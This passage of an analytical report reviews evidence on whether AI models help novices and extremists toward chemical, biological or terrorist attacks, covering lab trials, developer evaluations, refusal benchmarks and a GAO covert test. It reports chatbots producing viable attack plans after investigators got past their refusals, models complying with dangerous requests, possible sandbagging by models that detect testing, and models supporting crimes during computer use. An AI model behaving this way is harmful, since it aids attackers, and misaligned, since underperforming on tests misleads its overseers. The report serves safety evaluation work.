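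The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the score of the novices who had AI. About 80% of the people with AI reported that it gave them direct answers to key questions. Much of the measured uplift may therefore come from people passing on a model's answer, which earns full marks whether or not they understand it.

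People with AI did no better than those without it on one long virology problem, scoring 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most important published paper on the subject, and suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If so, AI helps with such a task mainly by finding the right source, and would help less if a group already had it. The evidence for this is weak, because some models refused to help and the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

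Refusals probably didn't lower the other scores much, since about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse, because their participants were working through test questions, not asking for help with an attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar effect on written work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable procedure for a virology experiment. AISI's researchers also tested some AI-written procedures in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible.

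### Why AI helped less at the bench

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, whereas Active Site's main outcome required success at three long tasks in a row. The gap is smaller when single tasks are compared. The low end of the computer study's range is about 2.4 times the accuracy, which is within the range for a typical laboratory task. The two effects could therefore be closer in size than the headline figures, though the best estimates are still far apart.

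The wording of the questions probably matters too. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, with the right technical terms and the details a model needs. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter and describe them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe.

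Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, the people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

These findings suggest that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, but incorrect advice from the models may also have held participants back. In a later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (published by SecureBio with researchers from RAND, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues report that the models often gave such advice. Hong and colleagues had seen the same thing in the DNA task, where people with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Novices can't easily tell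 good advice from bad, and an error that would lose only one mark on a test can waste days of laboratory work.

How much newer models will help novices depends on why the novices failed. If they failed partly because they followed bad advice, a more accurate model could help considerably, even with no improvement in their skills. Better text would help only a little if the cause was a lack of manual skill.

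Researchers also disagree about whether using AI more leads to better results. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models heavily were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding settles the question, because motivated people may both use AI more and work harder, while others may use it more because they are failing. AISI also reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no success rates for them or for a comparison group.

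### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices used 2026 models for laboratory work. AI development moves faster than such trials. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Developers released four leading models while it was running. The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether faster tests are still a good guide, and considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

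Indirect evidence suggests that newer models would be more useful. Rodriguez and colleagues show that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental results. These tasks are closer to the difficulties a novice faces than questions about textbook knowledge are, but the test still measures what a model can do, not what a person achieves with it.

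A repeat with new models could also understate or overstate the real danger. METR notes that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so a trial might understate what the model will eventually make possible. On the other hand, Active Site provided a working laboratory and everything the tasks required, and simplified some of the work. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that and then combine the separate tasks into one project.

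### A group with one trained member

These trials tested novices working alone, who are a poor model of an extremist group. Al-Qaeda's work near Kandahar, for example, relied on a member with a degree in biology. A trained member could help with what novices using AI found hardest and show the others techniques that text conveys poorly, so AI might help such a group more than it helps a beginner. But as with the planning teams, that member may already know much of what the AI would explain.

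The number of people in a group also changes how much AI adds. If five novices each tried to grow cells independently, with the success rates from the Active Site trial, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 98% without AI and 99.7% with it. AI would raise the group's chance of success by less than two percentage points, compared with more than 13 for one person, because the group needs only one member who can do the job. The group would benefit more from help with tasks that hardly any of its members could do. Assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks in the trial, and the models of 2025 often gave wrong answers about it.

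None of these studies tested a group with one trained member. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience in biology changed how much AI helped people grow cells, but nearly all their participants had very little experience. In the Los Alamos pilot, participants could ask biologists for help, which resembles having an expert in the group. However, participants with and without AI could all do this, so the pilot can't show whether the biologists' presence made AI more or less useful.

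METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. A trial of mixed teams would avoid some of these problems, because it could keep the harmless, well-understood tasks and would need at most one trained person per team. The organisers could form some teams of novices only and others that include one trained biologist, then give AI to half of each kind. If AI raised success more in the teams with a biologist, trials of lone novices would underestimate how much AI could help a group that includes one.

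## Automated tests and expert red-teaming

Active Site's laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, too long for a developer that wants to release a new model next month. Developers therefore rely mostly on faster tests, which measure a model's abilities directly instead of having novices use it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent test of OpenAI's latest flagship model, with preliminary findings produced within four days.

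The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers, which a computer can mark. Agent tasks are longer tests in which the model gets tools, such as web search and biology software, and has to complete a task with many steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, then judge how useful it would be to an attacker.

Refusals complicate all of these tests because they can make a model look less capable than it is. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same parameters as OpenAI's main model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Rosalind scored 78.3% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, while Astra scored 63.3%. Astra refused 29.2%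 of the questions and Rosalind refused 9.4%. Both were right about 85% to 90% of the time on the questions they answered, so most of the gap came from refusals.

Testers correct for this in different ways. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives Rosalind 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. SecureBio leaves refused answers out. Anthropic takes the best score from several versions of a model, including helpful-only ones. Counting refusals as correct can overstate what a model knows. Leaving them out can also overstate it if the refused questions are harder than the rest, or understate it if they are easier.

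### Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report combines these kinds of evidence in one table for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model explains how to interpret the test thresholds. Most of the tests can only rule out a dangerous ability, so a high score removes that reassurance without showing that the model has the ability. A few tests have a higher threshold and can count as positive evidence of danger, though no single result is decisive.

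The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. Many questions include images, and the test is meant to exclude anything a person could look up. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Human experts averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities (Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, 2025).

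The marking makes this gap look larger. Each question has several statements, and a model earns the mark only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect ones. If each question had five statements and the judgements were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 86.5% correctly would get 48%. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as the experts even if it is only moderately better at judging each statement.

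The table also includes two long agent tasks in virology, in which the model plans a workflow and writes laboratory procedures. A score below 0.5 rules out the ability Anthropic is concerned about, a score above 0.8 counts as evidence of it, and a score in between means more testing is needed.

Several results in the Opus 4.6 column came from other models. Anthropic used another model's result when that result was higher or when it had not run the test on Opus 4.6. The last column here comes from the system card.

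| Evidence | Result in the risk report | Model that produced it | Opus 4.6's own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.483 | Opus 4.6 | 0.483 |
| First long virology task | 0.89 | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 | Opus 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Expert red-teaming, known weapons | Increased risk, but critical errors | Opus 4 | Not run |
| Planning trial | 2.53 times the control group | Opus 4 | Not run |

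The risk report labels three of the four borrowed results but not the 0.912, which matches the score that the Anthropic system card gives for Opus 4.5. A separate table on novel weapons also uses an Opus 4.5 figure without labeling it. The table reports an average of 5.6 critical failures in plans that experts wrote with the model's help, but the figure for Opus 4.6 was 6.6. Both substitutions make Opus 4.6 look slightly more dangerous than its own results do.

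The risk report gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a score of 0.397 on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the system card gives the same score to the newer Sonnet 4.5. The two models may have tied, but a labelling mistake seems more likely.

The model had five attempts at each of the two long tasks, and the system card reports the best of the five. The risk report uses a different label for the second task, which usually means the share of items a model gets right at least once in five tries. Both measures can be much higher than the score on a typical attempt. If a model had a 38% chance of getting each item right on a single try, it would get about 91% right at least once in five. These measures are reasonable for finding the most a model can do, but a novice with five different answers would not know which one to trust.

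Strong models also score only slightly higher than weaker ones on the first long task. Anthropic counts Opus 4.6's score of 0.79 as reaching the 0.8 threshold, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that Anthropic offered with lighter safeguards, scored 0.76. The gap is wider on the second task, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.90 and Sonnet 4, another model with the lighter safeguards, scored 0.635.

### What experts found when they questioned the models

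Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience produced the red-teaming result in the table by questioning helpful-only and ordinary versions of Opus 4 over three days. According to Anthropic, they found substantially more risk in some parts of the pathway to a biological weapon, but also critical errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding. They judged that Sonnet 4 also helped somewhat, but not enough to increase the harm significantly.

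These findings are compatible, because a model can be very helpful with one step and wrong about another. The errors would stop "many" attackers, but a group with a trained biologist might notice an error that would defeat a novice, and so get much more out of the same conversation.

Anthropic did not repeat this exercise for Opus 4.6, but it asked more than a dozen specialists to test whether the model could help experts with novel weapons. The system card reports that they found it useful for summarising research and producing many ideas quickly, but not consistently capable of original ones. It also tended to agree with the user, invented citations and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. That last fault would matter most to a novice, who could not tell the plausible ideas from the implausible ones.

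Experts can ask follow-up questions and judge answers that an answer key doesn't cover. But their results are harder to compare, because another panel might ask different questions or judge usefulness differently. There is also no control group. A specialist may get more out of a model than a novice could because they know what to ask, but may also dismiss as obvious something a novice needs to be told.

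OpenAI recently tried to reduce the first of these problems. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. The exercise tested whether the model would offer dangerous ideas without expert guidance, but the panel was small, and experts cannot entirely set aside their knowledge when choosing which answer to pursue. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

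### Newer results from other developers

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on SecureBio's chart. The model also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on separate tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio describes these changes as mixed and sees no sudden jump in ability.

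SecureBio also asked the model to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. A version of the model without safeguards reached 78% to 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. This is a demanding test of computer work, but it includes no laboratory work.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 gave similar results, according to the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Scores fell slightly on the tests for the High threshold and rose a little on those for the Critical threshold. OpenAI still classed the model as High for biological and chemical weapons. It also found more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test might deliberately do badly, which would make it look safer than it is. thezvi raises this possibility for the biology results, but mainly because he worries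 about it in general.

Small changes in scores can also come from differences in how the tests were run. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected one of GPT-6 Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio had given it web search on that test but had tested the comparison models without it. That 2.4-point correction was almost as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on the Virology Capabilities Test.

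OpenAI has also begun trying tests whose answers are harder to memorise or look up. Turner describes one in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test draws on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers cannot have been in the model's training data. But 21 results are so few that, if each were a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would get 14 or more right almost one time in ten.

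Google DeepMind's results are harder to compare with these. The safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model runs to 217 pages, but thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various danger thresholds. AISI's most relevant published findings, from December 2025, cover novices writing procedures with AI's help and AISI researchers trying AI-written procedures in a laboratory. Laboratory tests are more convincing than checking answers against a key, but they produce no score to compare with the other results.

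Published tests for chemical weapons are much rarer than those for biological weapons. Anthropic still ran none of its own for Opus 4.6, though it monitors for chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", but none of their names refers to chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capabilities, but none for chemical ones. Some of these tests may still include chemical questions.

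One older question set has a chemical section of 408 questions, and Google published a result on it for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Ho and Berg think the set's questions often resemble a science quiz. The trial by Gupta and colleagues, in which volunteers planned chemical attacks, is more informative than any of these. Developers have concentrated on the weapons that could kill the most people, though most events in START's database involved chemicals. A model's skill in virology may also be a poor guide to its skill in chemistry.

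### Why beating experts does not settle what a novice can do

A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them or shows whether they have passed an important level. This can happen long before any model scores 100%. Every model in Anthropic's table beats the human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the expert score no longer works as a threshold, and Anthropic reports the results only to show the trend.

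Harder tests do not solve the problem if nobody knows what score should cause concern. On a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, biologists with PhDs scored 14% and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%. The Anthropic system card treats the result as only weak evidence about novel weapons, because a low score would be reassuring but no high score clearly indicates danger. Anthropic says its automated tests for novel weapons are now largely saturated, so it relied mainly on human trials and red-teaming to judge Opus 4.6. It also omitted from the system card some tests that had saturated with the previous model.

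Nearly all of these tests are proxies, harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous ones. A difficult proxy can still be a poor substitute for the dangerous task. One common question set inserts errors into published laboratory procedures and asks the model to find them. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version, and that invented errors may not resemble the mistakes people make.

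Simulations have a similar weakness. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. Turner quotes OpenAI as explaining that the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and that OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. Good performance would show what the model could do in an excellent laboratory, which most would-be attackers don't have.

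The Active Site trial is the most direct check on whether high test scores lead to success in the laboratory. By the summer of 2025, leading models were already outscoring virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they did not measurably help novices complete the trial's core tasks. Models that score 61% on the test might have a larger effect.

### Epoch AI's critique and later work

In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined eight developers' tests and found that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the publicly described sets were close to saturation, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the main exception.

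Ho and Berg's second complaint was that developers were secretive, often describing their other tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what a score meant. Some secrecy keeps useful information from attackers, but Ho and Berg thought developers also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores and who had carried out the red-teaming. They noted that a developer might have an incentive to test too little, because finding a dangerous ability creates extra work. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they ran such tests.

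They also argued that the tests largely missed manual skill and access to a laboratory, the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. They were not sure the sceptics were right. Many people already have access to laboratories, and virologists do not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other barriers.

Ho and Berg nevertheless supported Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add stronger safeguards to Opus 4. They thought the tests provided too little evidence to show that the model was either dangerous or safe. This position is consistent if safeguards are meant to address plausible dangers, but it means that a developer with poor tests could justify either caution or release, depending on whether safety or danger has to be proved.

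SecureBio has since answered some of these criticisms with a second version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which makes it harder to find the answer by a shortcut. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so the shortcuts that the new version blocks probably explain little of its success on the old one.

SecureBio's work also partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model. It published its methods, results and limitations in a technical report. It also compares models from different developers on the same tests, which Ho and Berg said was rare beyond the public question sets. But SecureBio relied on OpenAI for early access, and had less than three weeks between receiving the first version and delivering its final report.

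Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. If it tests models for that purpose, it will be examining the products of companies that provide much of its funding.

The Active Site trial was the kind of physical test Ho and Berg wanted, and it measured manual skill much better than a question set can. But the organisers provided the laboratory, and Ho and Berg had warned that trials with a provided laboratory might overstate how much AI would help an attacker starting from nothing.

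### Tests of help from other people

An attacker who lacks a laboratory might look for someone who has one, or for someone who already has a weapon. The ten tests that Anthropic lists for Opus 4.6 cover biological knowledge, research, design and laboratory planning. None measures whether a model can help an attacker find such people or a broker, recruit a specialist, or persuade a supplier to hand over something they should not.

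The long virology tasks consist of designing workflows and writing laboratory procedures, although their description includes the word "acquiring". The experts questioned Opus 4.6 about the process from first ideas and design to production and release. Anthropic does not mention getting a weapon from someone else as one of the stages, but its threshold for known weapons covers people who "create/obtain" them.

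Anthropic may still have tested it. The system card omits saturated tests and does not give the findings of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which spent a week questioning Opus 4.6. Anthropic also relies on partners for chemical assessments and has removed some passages from its risk report for public safety. The Deloitte team spent three days on the acquisition pathway for Opus 4 and could have asked about suppliers or accomplices, but Anthropic has not published any answers to such questions.

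None of the eight tests in OpenAI's Rosalind addendum appears from its name to cover this route either, though a name cannot show everything a test contains. SecureBio's summary of the GPT-6.2 Astra assessment describes tests of knowledge, agent tasks and refusals, as well as questioning by its own virologists. Virologists are well placed to spot an error in a laboratory procedure, but not to judge whether a message would win a smuggler's trust. The closest published test is still the nuclear smuggling exercise by Gupta and colleagues, which used human volunteers and did not involve a chemical or biological weapon.

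Developers have some reason to give this route a low priority. There is no clear case of an extremist group buying a finished chemical or biological weapon, and a test of persuasion has no set of correct answers to score against. But successful biological attacks are also rare, and developers still test whether models could help with them because the harm could be so great.

Testers could also use a proxy here, by having a model try to obtain a harmless but restricted item from a simulated supplier. A person or another model would play the supplier, with instructions to be suspicious. This would be much cheaper than a laboratory trial, and testers could repeat it with each new model. It would probably overstate the danger, because a real supplier would fear prison and could ask friends about the buyer.

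## How chatbots answer people who ask as terrorists

Developers remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do. But an extremist using an ordinary chatbot gets a model with its refusals in place, so the danger also depends on how the model responds to dangerous requests. A newer model may be more capable but also refuse more often. In an invented example, the newer model answers a tenth as many dangerous requests as the older one but gives real help three times as often.

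| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous requests it answers | 50% | 5% |
| Answers that are accurate and useful | 2% | 60% |
| Requests that lead to real help | 1% | 3% |

Real models also differ in this way. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily cooperated with simulated requests to design biological weapons. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, although o3 had already matched top virologists on a written test. A model with more expertise is evidently not always more likely to share it. Both companies warned that the tests were artificial and might not reflect how the models behave in ordinary use.

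Developers' published tests of how models respond to extremists are uneven. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism as a category of forbidden content and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions it as a red-teaming scenario. Neither company defines the word there, and Google's system card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, thinks developers and governments wrongly treat terrorism as a subset of cyber, chemical and biological risks, and has built its own test.

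### Tech Against Terrorism's first benchmark

The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published its first results on 1 July 2026 in a press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes the method more fully. The testers listed about 150 ways in which terrorists could misuse AI and chose 26 of them for this first round. They wrote three versions of each request, which differed only in the purpose the user gave. All the questions were in English, and each model got one chance to answer, with no follow-up. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, or about 90 per model.

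To judge whether an answer was helpful, they ran equivalent web searches to see what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded the difference between those results and the answer. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also considered accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer wouldn't help the person asking.

About a third of the answers gave usable help that a search would not easily find. Models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal or warning but then gave the content anyway, so counting answers that open with a refusal would overstate the models' safety.

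The one-third figure covers users who gave very different reasons for asking. When the user openly stated a harmful purpose, models complied 17% of the time. For other versions of the same requests, the rate was as high as 42%. The 17% figure is the better guide to how models treat someone who asks as a terrorist, though few real terrorists are likely to state their purpose openly.

The average is also a poor guide to the chatbots most people use, because each model counted equally, however many users it had, and 23 of the 27 were open-weight. The other four were closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's own service.

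LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* gives safety scores out of 100 for the best-known chatbots. Claude scored 98, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83. But the testers used a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer setting of the others. A more advanced model may be better at recognising a dangerous request, so part of Claude's lead could come from the version tested. The lightest setting is sensible to test because anyone can use it, but a fair ranking would have used it for all four.

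Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a floor, because a real user could ask again after a refusal. That is a reasonable claim about the models' willingness to answer, at least on the topics it tested. It is a less convincing claim about the danger to the public, because the testers graded text and did not measure whether anyone could carry out what it described.

### Results for chemical and biological weapons

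Models refused around 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of questions about improvised chemical weapons. The press release includes no separate figure for biological weapons.

The chemical result is probably based on very few questions. If the testers spread the questions evenly, each model got only three or four on each topic, little more than one request asked in three versions. A different request might have produced a very different rate.

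The low refusal rate may also reflect what developers worry about. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern catastrophic or severe harm, which a crude chemical device rarely causes. Yet extremist groups have used industrial chemicals far more often than nerve agents, so safeguards built around the worst cases could miss much of what these groups have done.

*Guardrails Under Test* also reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine of them gave accurate, usable instructions. These counts include explosives, the only example the article gives, so they don't show how many models helped with a chemical or biological weapon.

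Counting models that fail "at least once" also makes the result depend on the number of questions. If each answer were independent, a model that refuses 80% of the time would still answer at least one of ten questions about 89% of the time. The count reflects a real risk from persistent users, but it doesn't distinguish a model that slips once from one that always complies.

The benchmark also covers getting a weapon from someone else. Models refused only about a third of the questions about acquiring firearms and complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, or how a group avoids detection. Guns are legal to buy in many places and have a large black market, so these results don't apply directly to a nerve agent. Still, they suggest that models refuse questions about the practical side of a plot less often than questions about the best-known recipes.

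### The second edition

Tech Against Terrorism tested 162 models for its second edition, published in October 2026, and ranked 134 of them. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the researchers used 627 questions that a terrorist would need answered to commit an attack. Only two models passed, both from Anthropic. Three in five models would answer questions about planning a mass-casualty attack.

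Forty-one models gave four or more answers that a terrorist could use without further information. The results combine answers about attack planning, conventional weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with no separate figure for each. If every model was asked all 627 questions, a model could refuse more than 99% of them and still be among the 41.

More worryingly, 24 of these models gave a complete answer to a user who openly claimed to be a terrorist intending mass harm. Such a request should be the easiest kind to refuse because it has no plausible innocent reading.

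The two editions don't show whether models became safer or more dangerous between July and October, because the October edition covered far more models and used a different set of questions. Both editions included open-weight models with their refusals removed, which answered almost every question. Without the two such models in the July edition, the share of helpful answers would have been about 28% instead of a third, assuming each model was asked the same number of questions.

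LBC also ran its own investigation earlier in 2026, in which a chatbot gave instructions for making chemical weapons that went beyond what search engines offer. A single case like this shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often, or whether a person could make the weapon by following the instructions.

### The US government's covert test

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, released *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, a report that Senator Maggie Hassan had requested. Kevin Walsh and April Gamble wrote it, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

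The investigators tested chatbots on two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. Neither involved chemical or biological weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested in the spring as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and did not tell the companies. The report does not identify which chatbot produced which plan.

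All four chatbots at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They then checked the plans by doing research, visiting sites and talking to experts. Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosive devices would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

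The plans also contained mistakes. One chatbot proposed a date when no event was taking place, and others gave inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that a real attack would succeed.

In this test, unlike in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, the investigators could keep trying. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of their prompts and told GAO that a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. Walsh replied that his team had still got what it wanted. If each of 300 requests had an independent 1% chance of producing something dangerous, the chance of at least one success would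 be about 95%. A low failure rate therefore offers limited protection against someone who can spend a day trying, unless the company notices the pattern and closes the account.

### How the companies replied

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that its moderation varies by account type, so a test with one type may not show how Grok treats every user.

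Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify the findings. It mainly objected that GAO had no baseline and so could not measure uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

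OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. The objection is serious because the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. In the RAND trial, who took part seemed to matter more than whether they had access to AI. A team of government investigators may be much better than an isolated extremist at spotting and filling gaps.

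OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 of the answers on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It says Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the requests behind three earlier answers that OpenAI admitted had fallen short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the older model's failure rate was under 1% by OpenAI's own count, though even a few useful answers could help a plotter. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the comparison, and replaying old requests doesn't show how Astra would respond to an investigator who adapts to its refusals.

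Hassan called the report evidence that the threat "is no longer theoretical". It shows that safeguards on four leading products failed under sustained pressure, but it is weaker evidence about chemical and biological weapons, where the science is often harder and developers add extra safeguards. However, an attacker with a chemical weapon also has to choose a place and a time, even if a criminal network supplied the finished weapon.

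### When the model operates a computer

These tests mostly concern the information a chatbot provides. Some models can also operate a computer, reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard to carry out a task. Walsh compared the difference to that between planning a holiday and booking it.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in new tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in certain computer-use settings. The company's examples, quoted in Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), included "knowingly supporting — in small ways" efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

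"Knowingly" rules out cases in which the model had no way to tell what the work was for. "In small ways" could cover actions that an ordinary office worker would find easy, and Anthropic did not claim that either model had given anyone decisive help. These tests show that the models sometimes complied, but they don't establish how much closer a user would have come to a weapon.

The finding also limits what readers can conclude from Claude's high rank in both editions of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. A written question shows the model the whole request at once, while a computer task consists of many actions, most of which look routine on their own. A model that reliably refuses the question may therefore still help with the task, so a developer has to test both.

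An AI model that can operate a computer could help extremists more with obtaining a weapon from other people than with making one. It cannot do laboratory work by itself, but it can look for contacts, send messages and arrange payments. Neither Anthropic's finding nor the GAO test shows that a model could do this well enough to win a criminal's trust.

### Why compliance is not yet uplift

An answer adds to the danger only if it is also correct, goes beyond what the person could have found anyway, and is something that person can use. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with web searches addresses the second condition and partly the first. No grader can tell whether the person could use an answer just by reading it.

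How often a chatbot complies can be very different from how much its answers help. Novices in the Active Site trial used models with the filters off and did not do measurably better on the core tasks. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, expert-level instruction on chemical weapons did not lead to material uplift. Counting only compliant answers would have made both results look alarming.

*Guardrails Under Test* makes a good argument against dismissing compliant answers just because they teach the user nothing new. Critics of such warnings tend to imagine a single paragraph that makes a harmless person capable of an attack. Over a long conversation, a chatbot might instead correct small mistakes, ease doubts and make a lonely person feel that someone takes the project seriously. That could lead more people to attempt an attack. This effect is plausible, but Tech Against Terrorism's first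 benchmark could not detect it because each conversation ended after one answer.

Some help may also count as uplift even if all the information in it is public. A person who needs three weeks to gather scattered information may give up, make a conspicuous search or ask someone who informs the police. Getting the same information in an afternoon would remove those chances of failure. To measure this, a trial would have to record how long people took and how many gave up, as well as the quality of what they produced.

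### Why a refusal does not show inability

When developers train a model to refuse questions, its knowledge can remain intact. For example, GPT-6 Astra refuses far more biology questions than GPT-Rosalind-6 but is about as accurate when it answers.

In the GAO test, both chatbots in the bombing scenario initially refused to explain how to make the device but later supplied the information. A tester who stopped after the first refusal would have recorded both chatbots as safe.

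A weak model can also look safe if it answers every question but too badly to be of use. A benchmark that measures usable help may rate it as safer than a stronger model that refuses most requests but occasionally gives a very good answer. A more capable version of the weak model could then score much worse, even if it refuses just as often.

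## What groups and users have done with AI

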